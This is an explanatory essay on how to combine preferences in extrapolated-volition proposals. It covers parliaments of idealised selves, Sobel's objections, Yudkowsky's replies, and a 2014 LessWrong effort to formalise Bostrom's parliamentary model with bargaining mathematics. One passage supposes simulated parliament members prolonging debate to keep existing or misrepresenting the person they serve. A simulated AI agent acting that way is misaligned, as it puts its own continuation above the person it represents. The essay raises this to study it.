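Dai had already suggested in a post on decision theory that a preference could be a ranking of all possible histories of all possible computer programs. Such a ranking would cover nearly anything a person might care about, but he admitted that it seemed useless for deciding how to merge preferences. Even if Mara and Theo each had a complete ranking of this kind, the rankings alone wouldn't show how much weight to give each person.

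Dai finally restated the problem as one about finding preferences in general. He asked how anyone could identify the correct method for discovering people's preferences if those preferences determine which method is correct and nobody knows them precisely beforehand. After restating it, he was no longer sure the problem was real, since a better understanding of what preferences are might show what a correct method needs to do.

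Nesov didn't expect to find a method that would interpret every possible agent as that agent would wish. He thought designers would have to make a good enough guess, perhaps using detailed computer copies of human minds so they had to specify less themselves. He hoped there might also be a good way to verify the result. Checking that a method supports its own use wouldn't be enough, because both averaging and bargaining pass that test.

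## A parliament of one person's idealised selves

It can be hard to find out what even one person wants, because what she would come to want may depend on what she learns and when. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, and a co-author who used the name crazy88 wrote about this problem in a LessWrong post, *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. The post describes a parliament in which every member is an extrapolated version of the same person. The institute, by then renamed MIRI, put a citable version on its website in May 2013.

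Personal CEV is extrapolated volition applied to one person instead of to humanity. Muehlhauser and his co-author studied it because an AI might have to work out individuals' extrapolated wishes, at least in part, before it could find humanity's. A variant that Tarleton described in 2010 explicitly requires this step. The AI first extrapolates each person separately, by correcting her factual mistakes and letting her reflect. The extrapolated people then negotiate a single utility function for a superintelligence.

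### Advice from a better-informed self

Perhaps what is good for a person is what she would desire if she were fully informed. A simpler view is that whatever she desires is good for her, but she may want to drink from a glass because she thinks it holds water when it holds bleach. The philosopher David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible.

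This fails in a different way. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows, so she has no desire to look it up. Several philosophers therefore hold an ideal advisor theory, on which what is good for you is what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of you would advise your actual self to pursue. Rosati (1995) introduced the label in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Henry Sidgwick had suggested something similar in 1874, and John Rawls and John Harsanyi later gave their own versions. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning.

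Fred, who wanted the diamond but chose the wrong box, would get good advice from such a self. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists Harsanyi's and Railton's theories among the closest predecessors of Yudkowsky's view.

An adviser also has to communicate the advice. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that your fully informed self can't want you to have a desire that would be irrational for you, so what it could want you to want depends on what it could reliably tell you. A powerful AI doesn't have this limit, because it could act on your extrapolated wishes without first convincing you that they are yours. But you would then find it harder to notice a mistake.

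### A definition of value or a way to estimate it

Muehlhauser and his co-author thought that some objections to ideal advisor theories wouldn't apply to personal CEV. Ideal advisor theorists usually try to define what it means for something to be good for a person, and a definition has to give a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV only has to help an AI learn what is good for someone with reasonable accuracy, so that the AI can decide what kind of superintelligence to create. It can therefore be useful even if it is occasionally wrong.

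The philosopher David Enoch had explained in 2005 why the difference matters. A person keeps her watch's battery charged because the watch shows the right time only when it works properly, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and she would have no reason to charge the battery. Enoch used this comparison against theories that say a person's idealised responses make things valuable. The comparison also explains why better information helps an AI that uses extrapolation as a measuring instrument, provided there is something to measure.

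Arbital offers a candidate in its account of moral words, which makes "right" the fixed result of extrapolating a person's mind as it is when she asks. She may not know that result, just as she may not know how many apples are on a table. An AI could approximate the extrapolation and tell her something true about its result. The approximation is then like the watch, and the exact calculation is like the time. The approximation may be inaccurate, but the account still needs the exact calculation to have a result, and Sobel's objections give reasons to doubt that it does. Muehlhauser's distinction therefore defends the AI's method better than it defends Yudkowsky's account of moral words.

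A commenter on the 2012 post reversed part of the distinction, arguing that a theory of value may leave some lives unranked, while a procedure for making decisions needs to give an unambiguous answer. The commenter compared a theory of value to a theory of what counts as a heap of sand, which should be vague and would be suspect if it gave a sharp answer for every pile. This seems right about action, though it doesn't refute the post's point about accuracy. Even if a philosopher can call two lives incomparable, an AI that must help someone towards one of them needs some way to choose, however imperfect.

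### How the parliament of selves would work

The post outlines a procedure.

1. The AI simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development.
2. Some of these versions become members of a parliament.
3. The members vote on various choices and trade with one another.
4. The AI treats the result as an estimate of what the person values.

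The members of the parliament needn't be perfect, because they are extrapolated agents rather than idealised ones. The paper defined an extrapolated agent as what the person would become after certain changes or experiences, and an idealised agent as one with certain specified perfections, such as knowing every logical truth.

The authors credited the idea to Bostrom's 2009 post but left out much of its detail. They didn't mention the lottery assumption or a ban on blackmail, and they gave no rule for how many seats each kind of self should have. Muehlhauser later described the model as "still imprecisely specified".

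Muehlhauser and his co-author tested the idea against Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), which had called it unworkable to identify a person's well-being with the preferences she would have if fully informed. They discussed four of Sobel's objections to the fully informed adviser. Sobel wasn't attacking every theory that bases a person's good on her own attitudes, and he published a book defending such theories in 2016.

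### Too many voices

A person's values change during her life, so her fully informed self at 20 may value different things from her fully informed self at 60. In that case, she has a series of ideal advisers instead of one. When they disagree, ideal adviser theory doesn't specify whose advice determines what is good for her.

Muehlhauser and his co-author considered three replies. One could pick the adviser from a single moment, but the choice of moment seems arbitrary. One could claim that all the advisers would agree, but that needs an argument. Or one could combine their views, which requires a way to trade one adviser's preferences against another's. The authors compared this to the problem of comparing different people's utilities, except that it arises within a single person's life.

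Personal CEV faces the same objection, and the different ways a person could develop make it stronger. Even from the same starting moment, a person could reach different conclusions by meeting the same arguments in a different order. This is an example of the spread Yudkowsky described in 2004. Arbital's account gives a reason to start from the present, because that is when the person asks what is right, but no reason to prefer one path of development from there.

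The parliament combines the advisers' views by bargaining, so nobody has to put the preferences of the 20-year-old and the 60-year-old on one scale, as with the moral theories in Bostrom's parliament. This answers the third reply's difficulty, at least for an AI that needs something to act on.

But someone still has to decide which selves get seats. In Bostrom's model, a theory's share of the seats is the person's credence in it. No such number exists for possible selves. Suppose Lena must choose between living alone in the mountains and living with her family in a city. The AI extrapolates her from three ages, with these invented results:

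| Starting age | Versions that prefer the mountains |
|---|---|
| 20 | 70% |
| 40 | 40% |
| 60 | 20% |

If each age has a third of the seats, 43% of the members prefer the mountains and the city wins. If the AI uses only the first two ages, 55% do and the mountains win. Choosing which moments to sample can be just as arbitrary as relying on a single moment, which the authors had called arbitrary. Giving more seats to more probable paths wouldn't solve this, because the AI partly determines those probabilities when it decides which arguments Lena meets first.

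One commenter asked why a parliament of one person's idealised selves should be acceptable when people don't accept a parliament of humans as the final answer to comparing different people's well-being. Part of the answer is that fairness matters less within one person, because if a possible Lena loses the vote, no separate person has to live a life she hates, provided that the simulated Lenas aren't people. The result could still be wrong about what is good for Lena.

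The authors claimed only that they would consider themselves better informed about their values if they knew what such a parliament had decided. This seems plausible when the result holds under many ways of choosing the members. If 90% of Lena's versions prefer the city whatever the starting age, she has learned something, but she learns much less from a result that depends on leaving out one age. The parliament gives the AI an answer to act on, but whoever allocates the seats must still settle the philosophical question of whose view counts.

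### Lives that no single judge can compare

Two more of Sobel's objections share the premises that some lives can be judged only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, a lifelong monk may have to live as a soldier to judge a soldier's life, but afterwards he may no longer be able to live as a monk in the same way.

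An adviser who must judge both lives therefore needs a way to keep the first from influencing the second. Sobel considered amnesia the most plausible method. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and so on, and finally recovers all the memories at once.

He objects to judging lives from recovered memories because suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. After the amnesia ends, the adviser's outlook reflects every life she has led. She may misjudge the monk's life even though she remembers it, because the monk didn't share that outlook when he lived it.

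The process might also drive her insane. One could require the adviser to stay sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for her would go insane, in which case no suitable adviser would exist.

The parliament avoids both objections as Sobel stated them, because each member follows one course of development and nobody forgets a life or regains the memory of one. But Muehlhauser and his co-author acknowledged that if some lives can be judged only from experience, no member can compare her own life with all the others. The monk and the soldier may each underrate the other's life.

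The authors didn't discuss how this weakness affects the vote. Suppose every member prefers the kind of life she has lived because it is the only one she can appreciate. The vote then just counts how many members have lived each kind. If the AI seats 60 monks and 40 soldiers, the parliament chooses the monastery. Bargaining might produce a compromise, such as a few years of each, but no member would have experienced that life.

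Madness can also return as a problem if most of the lives a person might lead would drive her insane, because choosing members at random could then lead to what the authors called "a vote by the mad". Removing the insane members would require a standard of sanity from outside the parliament.

These problems are less serious if the judge is allowed to make mistakes. Gwern, a LessWrong contributor who had earlier analysed Sobel's paper at Muehlhauser's request, thought Sobel's argument rested on the premise that the system judging lives must never err. He rejected that premise because it would rule out other moral systems. A utilitarian, for instance, might face a bomb that goes off if a certain computer program ever stops running, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. If moral systems are allowed to err sometimes, advisers can also have incomplete information.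 Gwern quoted Murphy (1999), who suggested that a theory that required less information might escape Sobel's criticisms.

Anton Tupa denied that experience is necessary. In a 2006 doctoral thesis included in Gwern's survey, he argued that a judge could assess a life accurately from facts about it, without adopting the outlook of the person living it. If Tupa is right, Sobel's argument for amnesia fails, and a single well-informed judge could do what the parliament is meant to do here. The parliament helps most if experience matters a good deal but partial experience is enough for a rough answer. Muehlhauser and his co-author left open whether the members' limited knowledge would be enough for a good outcome.

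### Better off dead

Sobel's remaining objection is that an adviser who has known a far better existence might conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. She might feel about an ordinary human life as we would about our own after an accident that left us with severe mental damage. Death may sometimes be in a person's interest, but the adviser may recommend it because the life is much worse than hers, even if it is good in itself.

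The authors admitted that the parliament doesn't clearly help, and the objection still seems largely to apply. If each member has become so much wiser and happier that she pities the original person, their combined view will contain the same bias. Including some members whose lives are closer to ordinary would reduce the bias, but the AI's designers would have to decide how many to include.

One commenter thought the adviser would recommend raising the actual person to the same superior state as her extrapolated self, instead of killing her. If the AI could work out how to extrapolate her to that state, it should be able to bring her there. This is a sensible suggestion for a very powerful AI, but it doesn't help when such a change is impossible, and someone might not want to become so different.

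Yudkowsky proposed correcting the bias before asking for advice. He traced it to a finding from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make choices. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from their present position, and losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Experiments can exploit this to give people circular preferences, so an AI must already replace these relative judgements with consistent values for outcomes. It should then give the corrected self an accurate model of how the actual person would feel. The corrected self wouldn't see an ordinary life as a terrible loss compared with her own, and she would know that modest improvements would bring the original person great joy.

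Loss aversion alone doesn't quite explain the mistake. Suppose the adviser's life is worth 100, the ordinary life 40 and death 0, and that losses count double. From her position, the ordinary life is a loss of 60, which feels like −120, and death is a loss of 100, which feels like −200. She would still prefer that the person live. To recommend death, she must treat the ordinary life as a loss but death as neutral. Yudkowsky's correction would also remove that inconsistency, because it would put both outcomes on one scale, with the ordinary life at 40 and death at 0.

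If this answer works, it does so because of how the AI constructs each adviser, and it would work just as well with a single adviser and no parliament. It also doesn't address Sobel's more general point, which Murphy quotes, that the limits a full-information account removes help shape how people value things. A self without those limits might have a perfectly consistent scale and still care about different things.

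### What Yudkowsky endorsed

Yudkowsky replied to the post in two long comments. He saw extrapolation as a problem of building something a machine could calculate. He wrote that telling a chess program to make "good moves" is useless, even if one adds that good moves are wise and well informed. A programmer needs a test for winning positions that a computer can run. The program could then play perfectly by searching ahead with unlimited computing power, or approximate perfect play with less.

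He wanted the same for human values. The AI would build an accurate model of how someone makes decisions, separate what she ultimately values from her factual beliefs, and replace those beliefs with its own more accurate ones. The model of the person who chose the bleach would then choose water. Yudkowsky warned that this separation is hard because human decision-making is so messy. He added that simply giving the model more knowledge and running it forward might not produce a consistent utility function.

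In this comment he also said that Bostrom's parliament appealed to him mainly as a procedure, rather than as a plausible final theory of ethics. He called it an "effective-sounding procedure" for turning the different volitions one might extrapolate, even from one individual, into a single consistent result.

He endorsed the parliament explicitly in his other comment, where he answered Sobel's objections one by one. He wrote that the problem of too many voices had been on CEV's to-do list from the first day, because the original essay proposed evaluating a spread of possibilities. He was willing to point to Bostrom's parliament as "the best model yet offered" for doing this. He added that there could not be too many voices, and that the only limit was how many one could model on the available hardware.

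He therefore recommended the parliament as a way to combine the different volitions that extrapolation might produce. He compared it favourably with other proposals so far, without claiming that it was correct. He didn't discuss its voting rules or how to allocate its seats, and he didn't use it to answer the objections about memory, madness or death. He wasn't endorsing everything in Muehlhauser's model, and his recommendation doesn't by itself make the parliament part of CEV.

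His remark about hardware answers the worry that the AI might sample too few possible selves. A larger sample shows more reliably how they vary, just as a larger opinion poll measures voters' views more reliably. But a larger poll doesn't help if the pollster has chosen the wrong population, and more computing power wouldn't help the AI decide which starting ages to use for Lena.

Adding more voices could also do harm. An extremely detailed simulation of a person might be conscious, in which case the AI could create and then delete thousands of people to advise one. Muehlhauser and his co-author mentioned this concern, and one commenter illustrated it with a long passage from Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*, in which switching off such a simulation amounts to genocide. Yudkowsky agreed that the AI's model of possible lives should be abstract enough not to create people by accident,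 but he had no good idea how to build a volition that could judge conscious experiences without being conscious itself. Until someone works that out, it may be safe to run far fewer voices than the hardware allows.

Another commenter doubted that a practical system would simulate many enhanced copies of a person. If the AI used a more approximate method, Sobel's arguments about human beings going mad or forgetting might not apply. But if the AI never modelled distinct selves, it is unclear who would vote and trade in the parliament.

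### Standards that depend on the lives they judge

The parliament's members judge possible lives by standards that their own lives have shaped. One commenter called this a loop. He argued that the original person should be able to accept the standard, and that Sobel's amnesiac adviser and the parliament both fail because their standards come from experiences she hasn't had. He suggested fixing the criteria in advance, perhaps as a weighted average of long life, happiness, having children and influence on the world. The AI would score every simulated life, and the person could choose one she found acceptable from the top ten.

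Another participant replied that advisers are supposed to judge differently from the original person. Someone on strange drugs might think it wonderful to drink bleach, and a useful adviser would reject that standard. The participant added that the procedure would be unnecessary if a person already had a well-defined utility function. The first commenter said that the formula was only meant to illustrate how to break a loop.

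The reply is convincing against a fixed formula, since few people could write down their values so exactly, and they would probably regret trying. But that doesn't make every standard an extrapolated self might hold acceptable. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind desire-based theories as the idea that a person's life should be judged by ends that aren't completely alien to her own. If extrapolation can replace all of Lena's ends, a parliament of her later selves may judge her life by ends that are completely alien to her.

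Yudkowsky said that a version of him addicted to heroin would consider heroin a wonderful idea, but he didn't want the AI to treat the strength of that craving as a reason to give him heroin. He concluded that the person who has lived a life isn't always its best judge. He thought the AI should evaluate the future experiences by his present values, including the value he now places on fulfilling desires he might later acquire. He admitted that this moved Sobel's problem into the task of constructing the volition properly more than it solved it.

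He didn't apply this example to the parliament, but it is directly relevant to who should have a seat. A model that extrapolates people along many different paths could easily include the addict. If he is a member, he will vote for heroin and may trade his vote on everything else for support. The designers can exclude him by using Yudkowsky's test of judging later values by present ones, but the more they rely on this test, the less the result depends on the voting.

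Members might also fail to act for the original person even if their values are sound. One commenter imagined them prolonging the debate to stay in existence, or recommending whatever life would make the person most like them. They might decide that she is a different person and choose a life for her that would be amusing to watch. Bostrom could stipulate that his delegates care only about their theories, but a simulated person may care about herself. The AI would also need a way to make the members represent the original person faithfully, and the commenter suspected that this, along with choosing how to extrapolate them, would be most of the work.

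### Voting among ideal selves in later philosophy

Philosophers have continued to discuss disagreement among ideal selves without starting from CEV. In *Too Many Cooks* (*Synthese*, 2022), the philosopher A. Horne argued that idealisation often increases disagreement. Better information can narrow a person's options by removing misguided desires, but it also adds things she would love if she tried them. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit may have a reason to try it, and the same goes for careers and whole ways of life.

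Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, good relationships and interesting work, and cares intensely about the environment. One fully informed and consistent version of her might be a marine biologist, another a climate scientist, another a conservationist, and another a banker who invests in green technology. Another could be a violent eco-terrorist who finds her life meaningful and her comrades delightful. The terrorist despises the conservationist's comfort, and the conservationist is horrified by the terrorist, but both developed from the same desires.

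Horne gave two main reasons against choosing the ideal self that most resembles the actual one. Several ideal selves might be equally close, depending on whether one compares desires by number, strength or something else. Idealisation is also meant to correct the actual person's faults, so it is odd to prefer the adviser who has kept most of them.

Horne then considered a "democratic solution", in effect a parliament of ideal selves. Giving each self one vote works badly. Suppose each of Greenie's four peaceful careers gets 18 votes out of 100 and terrorism gets 28. Terrorism wins, although 72 selves might consider it the worst option, for much the same reason that X won in Harras's example. Under the Borda count, each self ranks all five options and gives them 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If the peaceful selves all rank terrorism last, it gets 28 × 4 = 112 points, while the peaceful careers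 average 222, so one of them must win. Horne thought that voting among ideal selves might tend to favour such moderate options and was fairly confident that some procedure could overcome the technical difficulties.

Horne's more serious objection was that the result would mean little to Greenie. She could never carry out the calculation herself, so she would rarely know what she had reason to do. Even if somebody told her the result, she might not care, because her ideal selves could have supported the same option for incompatible reasons. Desire-based theories attract many people because they connect what a person should do with what moves her, and the vote weakens that connection.

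An AI would change this objection, because it could do the calculation and act on the result without waiting for Greenie to feel motivated. That makes the parliament a more practical method, as Muehlhauser and his co-author intended. But the outcome would still feel no more like her own, which is more worrying when a machine can act on it without her agreement.

Horne preferred to let the actual person choose among her ideal selves. Under the "trusteeship solution", Greenie should do what would be recommended by whichever ideal self she would choose to be if she knew about all of them. She is like someone who appoints a trustee and leaves the decisions to the trustee's judgement. Her present faults matter less when she chooses because every candidate is already well informed and consistent. Horne compared this with ordinary decisions, such as turning down a powerful job because one doesn't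 want to become the sort of person who would succeed in it.

No real person could survey all her ideal selves, so an AI would have to show Greenie a selection. It could then influence her choice by deciding which selves to include and how to describe them, much as it could influence the parliament by allocating seats. But the parliament settles disagreement among the selves by bargaining, while Horne thought the disagreement left Greenie free to decide who to be. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, similarly concluded that a person can't forever try to approximate the self she would become under ideal conditions and sometimes has to create herself here and now. If that is right, Greenie's choice of career partly determines what her values will be, and an AI that settled the matter by a vote of her possible selves would have made that choice for her.

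## The 2014 attempt to make the parliament precise

By 2014 writers had proposed parliaments of moral theories and of possible selves, but nobody had written down exact rules for either. That September, Daniel Dewey asked LessWrong's readers to work on the rules together. His post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, took its method from the Polymath projects, in which mathematicians work on a research problem in public comment threads. Contributors were supposed to post small pieces of progress, including failures, instead of working alone for a week and returning with a complete solution.

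Dewey suggested asking what properties the model should have, how exactly the delegates should negotiate, and whether a good formal version would provably beat some other way of dealing with moral uncertainty. His example of a desirable property was Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no alternative is better for one party and at least as good for all the others.

### One decision and nothing to trade

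An early comment in the thread described a case that any parliament seemed to get wrong. Suppose someone on her deathbed has one last choice, between A and B. She has 51% credence in a theory on which A is very slightly better, and 49% in a theory on which A is a disaster. The 49 delegates who oppose A would concede almost any other decision for two more votes, but there are no other decisions to concede. A wins by 51 to 49. The lottery assumption doesn't help, because it only makes delegates more willing to trade, and here they have nothing to trade.

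The parliament was meant to avoid comparing the stakes of different theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt later explained how to describe cases like this one, where A is a disaster on one theory and slightly better on the other, without making that comparison. In their sense, a choice has high stakes for a theory if, by that theory's own standards, it matters much more than a typical choice.

The contributor who raised the case saw three possible responses. The first was to exclude such decisions from the model, but people do make important decisions on their deathbeds. The second was to accept that A is the right choice, which seemed "pretty terrible". The third, which the contributor thought most promising, was to let the strength of the delegates' feelings count, though this would probably mean limiting how tactically delegates could vote.

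Someone else proposed dummy bills, votes on imaginary questions that the delegates believe to be real, but admitted that the idea was ugly. The 49 could then win the votes they need by giving way on a dummy bill. This also gives a great deal of power to whoever writes the dummy bills. If the bills concern matters that the 51 care about deeply, the 49 can offer them a good trade and B wins, but if the 51 consider every dummy bill trivial, they have no reason to trade and A wins.

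### A cycle among three theories

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later wrote the bargaining paper with Greaves, pointed out that the parliament can also be inconsistent. He, Ord and William MacAskill had proved that some similar procedures produce circular preferences if one applies them after learning which options are available. He thought more or less the same proof would work for the parliament.

His sketch used the same circular rankings as Newberry and Ord's later example: A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. When only two of the options are available, the delegates have no room to negotiate, so the majority always wins.

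The deathbed case and the cycle both arise because the delegates meet when only two options are available, too late to trade a concession on one decision for one on another.

### Bargaining before the choice is known

One contributor to the thread therefore suggested that the delegates negotiate behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which decisions the person will face. They would agree on a rule that covers every possible decision. Cotton-Barratt thought the model needed something like this.

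To see how it would help on the deathbed, suppose the delegates know only that the last choice is equally likely to be between A and B or between E and F. Each number is how much better a side considers its preferred option, on that side's own scale.

| Possible choice | The 51 delegates | The 49 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Prefer A by 1 | Prefer B by 100 |
| E or F | Prefer F by 100 | Prefer E by 1 |

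If they don't trade and believe a lottery will decide, the 51 expect 0.51 × (1 + 100)/2 = 25.8 units, and the 49 expect 24.7. If they agree on B in one case and F in the other, both sides expect 50 units. When the choice turns out to be between A and B, the dying woman chooses B, although most of her delegates slightly prefer A.

This solution requires someone to say how likely the imaginary choices were. The 51 gain from the swap only if the choice between E and F has at least about a 1% chance of arising. The woman already knows which choice she faces, so it is hard to see what would make any particular probability correct. The contributor who proposed the veil was worried instead about delegates who have little to negotiate with.

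The veil doesn't automatically remove the cycle either. Suppose each theory gives its best option 10 units, its second 6 and its worst 0, and the three possible pairs are equally likely to come up. Under the circular rule, the delegates of the first theory get A from one pair, B from another and C from the third, for an average of 5.33 units. If the delegates instead drew one of the three rankings at random and followed it whichever pair came up, each of them could also expect 5.33 units. They have no reason to prefer the consistent rule unless they foresee that the person might face several of these choices in a row and end up worse off by going round in a circle.

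### What the delegates need to know about their own preferences

Another contributor tried to describe a session exactly. A hundred delegates vote on ten bills in a known order, and a majority decides each one. Each delegate has a number for how good or bad it would be if a given bill passed, and everyone knows everyone else's numbers. The delegates negotiate before the voting starts.

Readers soon found problems. If the votes are held one after another, a delegate who has already received a favour can break her promise to return it, so one reader proposed holding all the votes at once and another suggested letting delegates sell their votes outright. The value of one bill to a delegate may also depend on whether another passes. One bill might declare that cows are people, and another might ban eating people. A delegate who approves of eating cows but not human beings will support the ban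 only if she expects the bill on cows to fail. She therefore needs a value for every combination of results, and ten bills have 1,024 combinations.

One proposal avoided numbers by having each delegate rank all the possible combinations from best to worst. The reply used Bostrom's example of egoism and total utilitarianism. Suppose the two theories rank mixtures of donating and behaving selflessly in exactly opposite orders. The rankings give the delegates no reason to settle on donating 40% of the person's income and otherwise living selfishly, rather than donating nothing and helping old ladies across the road. Someone could also change the result by proposing a 39.9% donation, which would add a place to both rankings. To find a fair compromise, the delegates need to know how much better one option is than another.

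Arrow's impossibility theorem also applies to rankings, and another participant thought the group should address it at the start. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the group's preference between X and Y depends only on how the members rank X against Y. A contributor was happy to drop this condition, but agreed with another that adding a near copy of an existing option shouldn't change the result. Without this weaker condition, allies can split their votes between the similar options and lose.

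One participant tried to predict how rational delegates would trade, and expected them all to exaggerate. Each would claim to care as much as possible about every issue, to get more in return for giving way. Someone replied that because the delegates are imaginary, we can simply stipulate that they reveal their true utility functions. Like Bostrom's ban on blackmail, this solves the problem in a thought experiment but is harder to arrange among real AIs.

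### The Nash bargaining solution with unequal credences

Once each delegate has a utility function, it is possible to drop the voting and calculate a bargain directly. A contributor to the thread proposed the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the agreement with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. To allow for parties of unequal strength, one can raise each gain to a power:

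(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × …

Here u₁ is the utility Theory 1 assigns to the agreement, d₁ is the utility it assigns to the disagreement point, and w₁ is its bargaining weight. As in the version without weights, rescaling one theory's utilities doesn't change which agreement is best.

But someone has to choose the disagreement point and the weights. One contributor thought the natural disagreement point was the lottery that the delegates face if nobody trades, in which the probability of each theory's favourite option equals the credence in that theory. On this view, the delegates should bargain with equal weights, because the lottery already favours the more probable theories. The alternative was to choose a neutral disagreement point and give more weight to the more probable theories. One suggestion was the life of an ordinary person, who is kind to her family, gives to some good causes,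 cheats a little on her taxes, tells white lies and doesn't murder anyone.

A participant compared the two approaches using two theories with credences of 90% and 10%. An agreement could give them any non-negative utilities *x* and *y* for which *x*² + *y*² is at most 1. The participant reported that bargaining from the lottery with equal weights gives about (0.95, 0.28), while bargaining from (0, 0) with weights of nine to one gives (0.98, 0.16). Bargaining from the lottery therefore seemed better for the less probable theory.

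The figure (0.98, 0.16) is a mistake. From (0, 0), the rule selects the point with the largest value of *x*⁹*y*, which is about (0.95, 0.32), where *x*² = 0.9 and *y*² = 0.1. The product there is 0.197, compared with 0.133 at the reported point.

| Disagreement point | Weights | 90% theory gets | 10% theory gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (0.9, 0.1) | Equal | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Neutral (0, 0) | Nine to one | 0.95 | 0.32 |
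| Lottery (0.9, 0.1) | Nine to one | 0.99 | 0.16 |

With the correction, the less probable theory does slightly better from the neutral starting point, which reverses the participant's conclusion. The mistaken figure almost matches the bottom row, so the participant may have calculated the case in that row by accident.

The contributor who had argued for equal weights later realised that if every delegate bargains separately, a theory with 90 delegates appears 90 times in the product, which is the same as giving it a larger weight. Combining this with the lottery counts credence twice, in the starting point and in the weights, and roughly halves what the improbable theory gets. Greaves uses this combination in her slides.

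Suppose two theories are equally probable, and a compromise gives one of them 90% of the most it could get and the other 40%. A contributor suggested a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the compromise and a one-third chance of the second theory's preferred option, which gives both theories 60%. This matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an alternative to the Nash solution that gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. If disagreement is worth nothing to either theory, the Nash solution raises the chance of the compromise to five sixths, which gives the theories 75% and 50%. Choosing between the two rules requires a view about fairness, which Bostrom's description of the parliament doesn't include.

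### Is bargaining a disguised way of adding utilities?

One reader asked whether a weighted sum could replace the parliament. Every available action would get a score under each theory for how good it is. The reader suggested normalising the scores by dividing each theory's scores by its largest one, then adding them up, weighted by credence.

Cotton-Barratt pointed out that this rule isn't well defined, because adding a constant to a theory's utilities changes the result without changing the theory. If a theory rates two options at 1 and 2, dividing by the largest number gives 0.5 and 1. Adding 98 to both ratings makes them 99 and 100, and dividing then gives 0.99 and 1, so the difference between the options shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01.

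He preferred to rescale the theories so that their utilities all have the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers are spread. But this doesn't help the woman on her deathbed if one measures the variance only over A and B. With two options, equal variance makes the difference between them the same size on both theories, so the 51% theory wins again. To take into account that A is a disaster on the other theory, one has to measure the variance over a wider set of options and decide which ones belong in it. The veil of ignorance required a similar decision.

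Another contributor suspected that the parliament amounts to some rule of this kind. Each theory has limited power, so its delegates can press an extreme view on one issue only by giving way on others. Similarly, normalisation lets a theory rate two options far apart only by making its other differences smaller.

Cotton-Barratt devised a case to test this. A person will face either a choice between A and B or one between C and D, with equal probability. She has credence *p* in Theory I and 1 − *p* in Theory II.

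| | A or B | C or D |
|---|---|---|
| Theory I | A better by 2 | C better by 1 |
| Theory II | B better by 1 | D better by 2 |

The theories are mirror images of each other, so any even-handed normalisation must put them on the same scale, as in the table. A then has a higher weighted sum than B if 2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which requires a credence in Theory I above one third. C has a higher weighted sum than D if *p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), which requires a credence above two thirds. At *p* = 0.7, C scores 0.7 and D scores 0.6, so she should choose C outright.

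To find the Nash solution, start from the lottery. A theory that gets its way in both possible choices gains an average of 1.5 units. At *p* = 0.7, the lottery is therefore worth 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 units to Theory I and 0.45 to Theory II. The delegates do best to settle on A in the first possible choice, which matters more on Theory I, and bargain over the other. If *y* is the probability of choosing C, the agreement is worth 1 + *y*/2 to Theory I and 1 − *y* to Theory II. The product of their gains is

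(*y*/2 − 0.05) × (0.55 − *y*).

The product is greatest when *y* is 0.325 with equal weights, and when *y* is 0.415 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Both bargains make D more likely than C, while every even-handed normalisation chooses C. If the probabilities stand for vote shares in Bostrom and Ord's parliament, D wins. C gets a majority only if the credence in Theory I is above about 74% with weights equal to credences, or about 78% with equal weights.

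The difference arises because choosing A and C gives Theory II nothing, which is worse than the 0.45 units the lottery would give it on average. A weighted sum can do this to a minority, but bargaining can't, because no party has to accept an agreement worse than the disagreement point. Cotton-Barratt himself worked out the case of *p* = 2/3 with equal weights, where the weighted sum ranks C and D equally but the bargain gives C a probability of only one quarter. He concluded that the parliament, at least in this version, differs from every even-handed normalisation.

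### Harsanyi's theorem

That result seems to conflict with John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955. The theorem assumes that the preferences of a group and of each of its members fit expected utility theory, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. If a parliament meets these conditions, it must be adding utilities after all.

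In an earlier LessWrong discussion of the theorem, a reader had asked which of its assumptions a parliament breaks. One participant answered that the parliament as a whole probably doesn't fit expected utility theory, even if every moral theory represented in it does. Depending on how the delegates bargained, its choice between the same two options might even vary from one occasion to the next. The participant didn't think this was necessarily a problem for Bostrom, since someone can be morally uncertain about whether to obey the axioms of expected utility.

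Cotton-Barratt's case supports this answer. At *p* = 0.7, the bargain ranks a lottery between C and D above either option for certain. Someone who maximises expected utility may be indifferent between a lottery and its prizes but can never prefer the lottery to all of them.

Another participant in the earlier discussion argued that if the parliament's choice is Pareto efficient, some weighted sum would lead to the same choice. But the participant denied that this makes the parliament a weighted sum, and compared that inference to claiming that any calculation whose answer is a whole number above 1 is really a multiplication of prime numbers.

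A contributor to Dewey's thread made the related point that the scales in such a sum would have to change with the theories in the parliament and their credences. In Cotton-Barratt's case, a weighted sum permits a lottery between C and D only if the two score equally. At *p* = 0.7 this requires multiplying Theory I's utilities by six sevenths, but at *p* = 0.8 it requires halving them. Even with the right scale, all lotteries between C and D score the same, so the sum gives no reason to choose one over another. One must solve the bargaining problem first to find a sum that agrees with the solution.

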